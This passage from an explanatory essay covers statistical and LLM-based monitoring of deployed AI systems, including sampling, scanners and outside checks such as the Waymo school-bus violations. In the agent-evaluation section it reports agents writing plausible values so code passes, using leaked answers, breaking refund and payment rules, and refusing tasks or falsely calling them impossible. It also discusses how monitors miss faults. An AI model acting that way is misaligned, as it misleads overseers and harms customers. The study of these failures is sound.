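Yet a reader has a 95% chance of seeing the new fault at least once in 373 cases, or about 19 hours of work. A reader who sorts failures into types can notice a new type, whereas someone who only counts failures must detect a small rise against the random variation in all the old ones. This is the best statistical argument for careful reading, although it depends on the new fault looking different from the old ones. The reader also needs an earlier sample to show that the type is new, and even 373 earlier cases without it show only that its prevalence was probably below 0.8%.

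Slices can help in the same way. If the new fault occurs only among users who make up 5% of traffic, an overall rise of 0.8 percentage points means a rise of 16 points for them, from 5% to 21% if they started at the average. About 66 cases from that slice in each period are enough to detect it. Li found a similar effect in a partly simulated test on AI-written answers. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, even when it checked 30% of the answers closely. Separate monitors for each topic could detect the decline with the same amount of checking.

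### Sampling some slices more heavily

To get enough cases from a small slice, a developer can use stratified sampling: divide the traffic into slices, draw cases at random within each one, and choose how many to draw from each. The sample no longer resembles the traffic, so the developer has to weight the results:

estimated prevalence = sum over slices of (slice's share of traffic × fault rate in its sample)

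Suppose a reviewer reads 200 cases from dialect speakers, who are 5% of users, and 200 from everyone else, and finds 80 faults in the first group and 4 in the second. The raw fault rate is 84 in 400, or 21%. Weighting each group by its share of users gives an estimate of 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 400 random cases, and the fault rate for dialect speakers has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A random sample of 400 would typically include only 20 dialect speakers, which would give a margin of about 21 points.

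Developers can form the slices from almost anything in the log. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the model's reported confidence. If that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, the method saves less work, but the estimate remains valid because its validity comes from random sampling within each slice and from the weights. Where a company already uses a language model as a judge, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends moving human reviews to the areas where the judge predicts human ratings badly. This saves the most work when the judge does well on most of the traffic and badly on the rest.

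A developer can also vary the chance of selection from case to case. If a risk score makes one case ten times as likely to enter the sample, that case counts for a tenth as much in the estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, Amazon, 2026) combined this weighting with slices and tested it on six datasets. For a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labelled cases gave an estimate with about a ninth of the average squared error of random sampling, which is roughly the precision of 900 random cases. The gains elsewhere were often smaller. On breast-cancer data, selection by risk score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, and adding slices corrected this. On a second set of digits, adding slices reduced the benefit of the risk score.

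A misleading score does the most damage when it marks a faulty case as safe. If such a case had a fiftieth of the normal chance of selection, the reviewer will probably never see it, but if it is selected, it counts as 50 faults and distorts the estimate. Systematic errors may well be scored as safe, because a model that has never learned a dialect can be confidently wrong about it. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which concerns errors in labelled data, takes the sensible precaution of concentrating expert checks where they should reduce uncertainty most while also sampling some records in proportion to the number left in each slice.

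### Looking at the data more than once

A developer who tests a system's weekly audit figures at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if nothing changes (1 − 0.95⁵²). *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) states that any test designed for a fixed sample size will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it. In Li's experiment, a standard test rerun after every new observation raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

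Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. Many of the recent ones use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and bets against a fault rate of 5%. Each faulty case multiplies the money by 2.9, and each sound case multiplies it by 0.9. If the rate really is 5%, the game is fair:

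0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1

In a fair game, a gambler who cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The developer can therefore check the winnings after every case and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the fault rate were 20% from the start, the alarm would come after about 25 cases on average. If the rate were 5.8%, it would take thousands of cases, even with the best choice of bets.

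This protection can make detection slower. On a standard benchmark, Farran's monitor detected changes about as often as the strongest alternatives, but took much longer to detect those that affected only part of the data. The developer also has to decide which changes should count as faults. In a recession more borrowers default, but a bank's model may still rank them correctly. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) therefore takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests whether the borrowers who defaulted were the ones the model had scored as risky.

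The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the data, and real traffic can violate them. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), sequential detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs on real streams of forecasts, at every threshold tested. Switching detectors did not help. The paper recommends running any detector on data known to be clean and publishing how often it raises an alarm. It also found that existing methods offer little guidance on how to respond to an alarm without causing harm if the alarm is wrong.

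### The argument for statistical monitoring in medicine

The fullest argument for making such tests routine comes from medicine. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals usually check their models by hand, at irregular intervals, and mainly for average performance, so a decline may harm patients before anyone notices. They cite a finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release.

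That figure comes from a review of the FDA's public documents on 692 devices authorised by 2023. It measures what makers disclosed, so some may monitor their devices without mentioning it there. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 16.7% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had a predetermined change control plan. This doesn't directly update the earlier figure, because such a plan covers future changes to the algorithm and need not include how the maker will look for faults. Only 15.5% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity, so outsiders have little information about which patients a device might fail.

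Dolin and colleagues propose to treat monitoring as a series of formal tests. One type of test asks whether the patients or their data have changed since release. Another compares performance before release (M₀) with performance afterwards (M₁) and raises an alarm only if the evidence shows a decline larger than a tolerance τ:

M₀ − M₁ > τ

The hospital has to set τ in advance, based on how large a decline would matter to patients. A further test measures how correct and incorrect predictions are distributed among patients, and can detect a decline in one group even if the average stays the same.

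The main obstacle is that correct answers arrive late and are expensive to get, so Dolin and colleagues want methods that choose which cases an expert should label, such as those where the model's predictions are least certain. They acknowledge that finding the affected subgroup and detecting gradual decline are still open problems.

Their case against current practice is convincing, but they offer no trial showing that hospitals with formal tests catch more faults. They criticise a rival family of methods for assuming that the order of cases doesn't matter, which is often false in hospitals. But their own tests assume that cases within each period are independent, and repeat visits by the same patient would violate that assumption. They also limit the proposal to predictive models such as risk scores. A chatbot's answers can be wrong in many more ways, so the first step is usually to read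 them and decide what counts as a failure.

### Rare and severe faults

Small samples are weakest at catching faults that are rare and severe. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests. Someone who reads 300 randomly chosen answers has about a 3% chance of seeing even one dangerous answer, however carefully they read.

Defenders of sampling reply that the reviewer should read more from the slices of traffic where a fault would do the most harm. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental health crises, which might be 5% of a chatbot's conversations but deserve a larger share of the sample. Suppose that questions about doses of medicine make up 1% of traffic, that 1% of the answers to them are dangerous, and that no other answers are. Reading 300 answers from that slice gives a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer. A random sample of all traffic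 would need nearly 30,000 answers to give the same chance.

This approach already works at scale for known types of fault. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that ran daily for a year on a content platform. It sampled more heavily from items that many people had seen or that a risk score marked as likely violations, then reweighted the results. In simulations with rare violations, its intervals were noticeably narrower than those from uniform sampling.

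But the platform knew which violations it was looking for, while the chatbot's developer has to suspect that the fault involves medicine before sampling more answers about it. If the dangerous answers are about mixing cleaning products, reviewers will find none of them by reading extra answers about doses, and they will have less time for the random sample, which might have included some. The developer can reduce this risk by reserving some review time for random cases, but a random sample of 300 still has only a 3% chance of including the fault.

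## The case for having software read every log

A scanner can read every answer a service gives, so it can find rare faults that a small random sample would probably miss. Supporters of scanning conclude that language models have removed the limit on how many answers can be reviewed, and that people now need to see only the cases a scanner flags. They accept that someone must first think of looking for a fault, but they would then leave the search to software.

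Having software read an AI system's logs costs little compared with running the system. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs of AI agents, which used 2.5 billion tokens. At the price they list for GPT-5 ($1.25 per million input tokens), a scanner could read all of those tokens once for about $3,100, plus the cost of writing its verdicts. Running a separate scanner for each of ten faults would cost ten times as much.

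### Building a scanner in seven steps

The guide by Dubois and colleagues sets out a seven-step method. Its running example comes from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises on which agents had done worse than expected.

1. Define the purpose. The team wanted to know whether something other than a lack of skill was lowering the scores.
2. Prepare a database. They removed incomplete runs and collected 1,247 transcripts from four models.
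3. Explore the logs by hand. In some low-scoring runs the agent had called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.
4. Refine the question. A general doubt about the scores became a question about refusals, with a list of signs to look for.
5. Develop the scanner. The team wrote instructions for a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent balks but then makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task).
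6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for instance to rerun the refused tasks or compare models.

The team first searched for the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals, but the wording of refusals varied, especially across model generations, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. The scanner also had to read whole transcripts, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

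In early trials, the language model sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the team marked more clearly where the transcript began and ended. Scanners also sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend that a scanner give its explanation before its verdict and cite the lines that support the verdict.

On 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled, the scanner distinguished refusals from non-refusals with an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. The scanner chose the correct category out of the four 99.0% of the time. These results are excellent, but refusals can be identified fairly objectively. The guide also lists GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes the scores to Claude Sonnet 4, although it recommends that developers validate again whenever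 they change the model.

After studying the results, the team widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and claimed the task was impossible. They then tested the scanner on the same validation set again. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends testing on cases that were not used to refine the instructions, because instructions tend to do well on the cases they were adjusted to fit. The people who check a scanner also need to read some of the cases it did not flag to find out what it misses.

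### What scanners found in agent tests

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They reviewed 2,184 transcripts from four of these sets with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to check transcripts against written criteria. The language model was GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed.

The scanner found behavior that a pass-or-fail score doesn't show. In eight cases an agent came across the answers to a web-research test online, though at least two didn't use them. Other agents wrote plausible values into their code so that it would pass. At a simulated airline desk, one agent refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100, and another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. An agent that overcharged a customer would get the same failing score as one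 that did nothing.

TAU-bench, the airline test, comes with an agent that receives a file of worked examples before it starts. After about $1,000 of runs, the scanner also found that this file contained questions from the test itself, and Kapoor and colleagues discarded all the results from that agent. Final scores could not have exposed the leak, because an agent that has already seen the questions just looks capable.

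They then checked samples of flagged runs by hand, using one criterion from each of three tests. The flags were right in 87% of 49 runs, 94% of 36 and all of 31. These figures measure only precision, and a scanner that gets every flag right could still miss most of the faults. Kapoor and colleagues did not estimate how many cases the scanner had missed, because that is much harder with long, complex transcripts.

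The wording of a criterion can also create a pattern in the results. In the web-research test, the scanner reported an "environmental barrier", such as a crashed browser, in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. But the criterion applied only to runs that ended without a final answer, so a flagged run was very unlikely to be a success.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* used scanners to look for errors in the airline test itself, and people then checked each task. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average rate at which agents succeeded five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Much of that rise was inevitable because the search had started from tasks that almost every agent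 failed. Dropping 25 tasks that no agent ever solved would double the score even if none were faulty. Another team had independently found many of the errors, which is better evidence for them than the higher score.

### Screening live conversations

Test runs have a known task and usually a known answer, while production traffic has neither. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects live customer-service conversations day and night at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta wanted to replace an agent built on GPT-5.4 with its own smaller model, and used the faults found in that model's conversations to train it further. A separate, more powerful language model carries out the inspection, so the deployed model never evaluates its own conversations. The inspection has six stages.

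1. The system saves a fixed copy of each conversation with its tool calls, order records and the company rules then in force. It hides existing quality scores and the name of the model from the judges, who might otherwise repeat an earlier verdict.
2. A screening model scores every conversation for how suspicious it looks and notes the evidence.
3. A limited number of conversations go forward. They include the most suspicious ones with strong evidence, some near the threshold, and some that scored low or belong to rare types.
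4. An analyst model reports on what the customer wanted, what the agent did and whether it broke a rule, and links each conclusion to a place in the record.
5. An independent reviewer, also a model, challenges the report.
6. A final gate confirms a fault only if the reviewer agrees, the evidence is complete and the report identifies a single turn where things went wrong.

If the system cannot reach a verdict on a conversation, it records the conversation as inconclusive, never as sound. A further step looks for the cause of each confirmed fault, and only the model's own errors become training material.

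The third stage weakens the claim that language models have removed the limit on review capacity. Thorough analysis is expensive even when software does it, so Keeta has to choose which conversations receive it. The selection includes low-scoring conversations to catch kinds of fault that the screening model doesn't yet recognise.

To compare versions of its model, Keeta applied the same inspection to 559 simulated conversations. Over five rounds of training, the rate of confirmed faults fell from 6.42% to 1.97% (11 cases). The GPT-5.4 agent's rate was 4.60%. Among real customers, satisfaction with the first version was 4.6 percentage points lower than with the GPT-5.4 agent. Satisfaction with the last version was 1.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

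Confirmed faults fell sharply, but Jiang and colleagues describe the rate as a lower bound because the count excludes any fault that the screening model misses. They have not yet reported how the verdicts compare with human labels. Training on the faults that an inspector finds may also teach a model to avoid what that inspector detects. The last round of training more than halved the fault rate but slightly lowered the share of simulated cases that the model handled correctly.

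The fault rate can be badly misleading on its own. In one failed experiment, a different training method produced a model that passed customers to a human in its first reply. Only 1.88% of its cases had confirmed faults, since it did very little that could go wrong, but it handled just 15.1% of the simulated cases correctly. To avoid this problem, Keeta combines the two measures when it decides whether to release a version.

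### Why most alarms can be false

If a fault affects 0.1% of a million cases, a scanner with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity will flag 900 of the 1,000 faulty cases and 1% of the 999,000 sound ones, or 9,990. People would then have 10,890 cases to check, of which about one in twelve is actually faulty. At three minutes each, this would take about 545 hours.

The same scanner looks much better when the fault is common.

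| Prevalence | Cases flagged | Real faults among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,000 | 90,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 18,900 | 9,000 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 10,890 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |

Kapoor and colleagues' scanner found violated instructions in 67% of failed runs on the web-research test. If a fault is that common, even a mediocre scanner is usually right when it flags one, so the precision they measured is little evidence of how precise the scanner would be on rare faults.

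For a rare fault, specificity matters more than sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would add 100 real faults to the 900 already flagged, but it would not remove any false alarms. A specificity of 99.9% would cut the false alarms to 999, so nearly half of the flagged cases would be real faults.

A developer can also have a second scanner check the flagged cases, as Keeta does with its reviewer. If the second scanner had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on 810 real faults and about 100 false alarms. But language models often misjudge the same cases. If the second scanner repeated just a tenth of the first one's false alarms, about 1,000 would remain, and fewer than half of the cases passed on would be real faults.

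### Estimating how common a fault is

A developer may want to know only how common a fault is, without examining each case. The flag rate is a poor answer. In the example it is 1.089%, nearly eleven times the true prevalence. It mixes real faults with false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

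prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI judges, using sensitivity and specificity estimated from cases that people have labelled.

For a rare fault, those estimates have to be very accurate. Suppose the developer believes that specificity is 99% when it is actually 98.9%. The scanner then flags 900 real faults and 10,989 sound cases, or 1.1889% of the total. The formula gives a prevalence of 0.001889 / 0.89, or 0.21%, about twice the true figure. If specificity is 99.1% instead, the estimate falls slightly below zero.

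To measure specificity to within a tenth of a point, people would have to label about 38,000 sound cases. If they labeled that many randomly chosen cases instead, they could estimate the prevalence directly, to within about 0.03 points, without a scanner. Real validation sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar, and estimated its specificity at 96.8% from 94 pairs. The 95% interval is about 91% to 99%. If the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the corrected estimate would be negative, so the study set such estimates to zero.

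When a scanner is poor, correcting for its mistakes magnifies errors in the correction's inputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. If sensitivity were 20% and specificity 90%, the formula would divide by 0.1, and any error in the flag rate would be ten times larger in the corrected estimate.

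The correction also assumes that the scanner is equally reliable on all cases, which is a serious weakness when the aim is to find systematic errors. Suppose a scanner's specificity is 99% on most conversations but 95% on those in one dialect. It will wrongly flag error-free conversations in that dialect five times as often, and the developer may conclude that the deployed system makes more errors in that dialect. A scanner with low sensitivity for the dialect would hide a real failure. People have to label conversations in that dialect to distinguish the system's errors from the scanner's.

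### Correcting the scanner with human labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, explain it as a way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. The scanner labels everything, people label a random sample, and the developer uses the sample to find out how far the scanner's rate is off:

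estimated prevalence = scanner's rate on all cases − (scanner's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose a scanner flags 12% of a million conversations. People label a random sample of 1,000 and find 80 faulty conversations, while the scanner flags 115 in the same sample. The scanner's rate is 3.5 points too high in the sample, so the estimated fault rate for all the traffic is 12% − 3.5% = 8.5%. The method works even with a poor scanner, but a good one makes the estimate more precise. If the scanner caught 70 of the 80 faulty conversations and wrongly flagged 45 others, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 for the human labels alone.

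A tuned version of the method weights the scanner's labels by how well they match the human ones. In this example, it would put the prevalence at 8.3%, with a margin of about 1.2 points. People would have to label nearly twice as many conversations to be that precise without the scanner. Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, even the untuned method is more precise than the older correction based on sensitivity and specificity. With the older correction, though, a developer can reuse the scanner's measured error rates on another system, as long as those rates stay the same.

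Rare faults are again difficult. With a prevalence of 0.1% and the scanner from the earlier example, 1,000 random cases would contain on average one real fault and ten false alarms. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, the untuned estimate would have ten times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone, so the developer would do better to ignore the scanner. The tuned version would give the scanner very little weight and have about 7% less variance than the human labels alone.

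The developer can get more from the same effort by having people label 500 flagged cases and 500 unflagged ones, then weighting each group by its share of the traffic. About 41 of the flagged cases would be real faults, enough for a fair estimate of how many faults the scanner has found. The number it has missed would remain uncertain, because even if people found no faults in the 500 unflagged cases, up to 0.6% of all unflagged cases could still be faulty. That is about 5,900 in the million, compared with the 900 that the scanner found.

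Dubois and colleagues suggest collecting more data or writing artificial examples when a category is rare. A developer could estimate sensitivity with little effort from a few hundred artificial faults, but the estimate would be too high if those faults were more obvious than real ones.

### Who checks the scanner

Critics object that if developers cannot trust a language model to do a job, they have little reason to trust another one to grade it, and a third model that graded the grader would need checking too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* discusses this objection and a complaint about cost, since a powerful model may have to read million-token transcripts several times while people refine its instructions.

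The paper replies that an imperfect scanner can still provide valuable information at a reasonable price. Looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished transcript is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can be a competent scanner. A scanner also reads the transcript only a few times, whereas an agent calls the model at every step. The paper adds that reading a few logs closely is worth more than running additional tests, which supports careful sampling at least as much as it supports scanning.

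The claim that grading is easier is plausible, but it depends on the fault. A grader can immediately spot a reply in the wrong language, but it may have to work through a whole tax calculation to find an error. Human labels are a better answer to the regress, because prediction-powered inference doesn't assume that the scanner is reliable. The regress then stops with people, whose labels can also be wrong. If they overlook the same faults as the scanner, the estimate will be too low.

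Checking only the model is also not enough, because the system around it can lose what the model finds. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used computer-generated conversations to study an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review of that batch confirmed 23 distinct defects. Recurring faults across the project included items in the cart that had not been ordered and purchases that went through without clear confirmation.

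The judge model had picked up many of these problems. It wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described trouble with the cart or the confirmation step. But its instructions allowed it to score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised the service. It recorded 113 of the 114 problems as faults of tone. The check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

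Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction based on sensitivity and specificity fails here. When a check flags nothing, the formula can't give an estimate above zero, however many faults there are. Prediction-powered inference would still work, because if neither the full set nor the labelled sample has any flags, its estimate is the fault rate that people found in the sample.

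## The case for looking beyond the developer's logs

People who favour looking beyond the developer's logs expect many automated checks to miss faults, as the coffee-ordering agent's did, because the same assumption often causes both the fault and the monitor's failure to detect it. An engineer who believes that every customer orders in English will build an agent for English and then test it in English. Customers don't share that belief, and they know whether they got the right coffee. Outsiders may also have their own records, such as a bank statement, a medical file or a video, which the developer's mistakes cannot distort.

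### Why another internal check may add little

Suppose a developer runs two checks, each of which misses 20% of faults. If they miss faults for unrelated reasons, only 4% of faults get past both. But if half of each check's misses come from an assumption the two share, those faults, 10% of the total, get past both, and about 11% of all faults go unnoticed. A third check built on the same assumption would still leave about 10% unnoticed. Adding an outsider who misses half of all faults, but for unrelated reasons, would instead bring the figure below 6%.

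*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes two failures in a personal-assistant system that Wu designed and runs. In one, a component looked for a file in three places, but the installation process had put it somewhere else, so the component ran without its filter for five days. Its tests passed because the test folders had the same wrong layout. In the other, 12 tests passed on text with a heading format that the live system never produced, while the user received three messages instead of four.

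### What one user noticed

Wu's assistant runs on a single Mac, carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to a person through messaging apps. By June 2026 it had 4,286 software tests and 827 further automated checks. From 9 April to 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the assistant failed while its automated indicators looked healthy. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person looking at the output as a user caught roughly 70% of them, sometimes from just an impression that a digest "looks shallow".

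Some of these failures were much easier to notice from the user's side. For 13 hours, the assistant answered every message with a code that another component deleted, so the user received nothing even though each component was working as designed. A new daily analysis never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. A job that never runs writes no log for a scanner to read, but someone who expects a report every morning can notice that it is missing.

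The longest undetected failure lasted 60 days and affected backups to an external disk. The operating system was denying access to both the backup program and the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Wu found the cause only in the operating system's audit log, which the assistant's software had no part in writing.

In four incidents the system turned bad input into convincing falsehoods. The most elaborate began with one malformed character.

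1. Every night, a job sent about 290 notes to a language model in batches, then asked a model to find themes in the results.
2. A malformed character in text from the web cut one request short, and the server replied with an error page, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job printed its error messages on the same output channel as its findings. The next program saved everything on that channel, so the errors entered the store of findings.
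4. The second model looked for a theme in this material and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after the website where developers share AI models.
5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine news digest.

The digest reported a crisis that never happened, and no test failed. The most important fix was a single redirection command that sent the error messages to a separate channel. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", and it is the kind users are least able to report, because a reader who believes the digest has nothing to complain about. To catch the error, someone has to know, or check, that the crisis never happened.

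The 70% figure comes from Wu's eight-week study of one system, and an unusually attentive operator may have noticed more than most users would. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system and draft the paper, classified the incidents without an independent judge. The collection contains only failures that the tests missed, so it does not show how many faults the tests caught. It also excludes failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study, so the true share found by users could be lower, and some failures could have gone unnoticed for longer than the longest recorded.

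The study also supports looking at the output more than it supports relying on outsiders, since the attentive user was the system's own developer. Any developer could do the same, and Wu now sets aside half an hour a week for it, with no coding allowed. A language model also reviews the previous day's output. This reviewer has found real faults, but it had a file-location bug and once reported a complete message as cut off.

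Wu also found that the automated checks could not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents in advance. That result is partly due to how the incidents were selected, because one that the checks had caught early would not have been on the list. In 12 cases, the checks had no category for the kind of fault involved. This supports the argument about shared assumptions, since people don't write checks for faults they haven't thought of. After Wu added new checks, they would have at least partly blocked 13 of the 15 incidents from happening again.

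*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar but less dramatic pattern in incidents at Microsoft, a much larger operation, from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automated monitors detected the rest. Users often found the incidents in which the service ran normally but returned bad content. People also had a lower false-alarm rate than the monitors (6.6% against 11.0%).

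However, "people" here includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and their monitors have probably improved since. The human reports also took longer to resolve, partly because a monitor's alert often comes with diagnostic data and a link to instructions. A customer's report that the answers have become strange may be right, but it gives an engineer little information unless the developer can find the conversations in its logs.

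### School buses in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, has provided an outside check on Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Texas drivers must stop when a school bus is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Cameras on the district's buses film vehicles that pass anyway, so the district can count violations without information from Waymo.

The district had this footage but didn't see the pattern at first. An assistant chief of the district's police said that bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district reviewed its videos only after a Waymo car passed a bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A media report of that incident also led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to open an investigation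 in October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency knew of only that case but thought earlier ones were very likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The Austin videos soon showed that the mistake had happened repeatedly. The school district, Austin ISD (2025), wrote to Waymo on 20 November that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

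Waymo had found the fault too. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that the company identified the first known event through field monitoring on 22 September, and that engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause in October. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could register as an obstruction and drive on. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and later issued a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

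This weakens the strongest version of the outsiders' case, because Waymo's own records revealed both the fault and a cause. The district's videos were more useful for checking whether the fix worked. Waymo had assured the district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place, but five of the 19 violations came after that. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the update, so the district concluded too early that it did not work. But the violations continued after the whole fleet had it. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported a total of 24 by mid-January 2026, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported another on 25 March.

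One of the January cases shows how a wrong judgement can enter a developer's records. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport-accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. A reviewer who relied on that answer would have found no error. The incident also suggests that the violations had more than one cause, since changing the car's predictions would not prevent a person from giving the wrong answer.

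In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency is examining whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March. This is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera and someone to review the footage, and schools close for much of the summer.

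Neither Waymo nor the school district can calculate a failure rate alone. The district can count the times a Waymo car passed a bus, but it doesn't know how often the cars stopped correctly. NHTSA (2025) therefore asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Their counts of failures also differ. Waymo linked 12 citations to the recalled software, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, while the district counted 19 violations from August onward, whatever the cause. A fair comparison would also need the rate for human drivers, five of whom passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January.

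### How much voluntary reports miss

Few developers have an outside party, such as a school district, filming their product's failures. Most outside information comes from people who choose to complain, and researchers have measured how incomplete such reports can be in hospitals. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) used a review of 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals. Nurses screened the records for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating room, and two physicians independently examined each record that had at least one sign. The physicians identified 498 adverse events, which are injuries caused by the care rather than the illness.

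The researchers then looked for each event in the hospitals' staff incident reports, informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims. They found 18 of the 498, or 3.6%, even though the hospitals had more than 9,000 usable reports from that year. Of the 83 reports about patients who had suffered an adverse event, 60 concerned something other than that event. Staff and patients also noticed different things, and only one event appeared in both a patient's complaint and a staff report. The physicians judged the events that staff reported to be more preventable than those that patients reported.

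The researchers started from the events in the records and excluded 339 reports about patients whose records showed no adverse event. If some of those reports described real harm that was missing from the records, the study could not detect it. The study is strong evidence that reports omit most of the events that careful review finds, but it doesn't measure how many events the review itself misses.

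American hospitals show why people fail to report. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) estimated that hospital incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of harm events among patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Staff had not considered another 61% reportable. They usually reported events like the remaining 25%, but hadn't done so in these cases. A reminder might help with these lapses, but it wouldn't help with the 61%, because people don't report what they don't regard as a fault.

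A later review, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found a smaller gap, perhaps partly because it also counted other surveillance systems. Narrow definitions of harm were again a common reason for the omissions, and hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported five of the 15 captured events that they were required to report externally.

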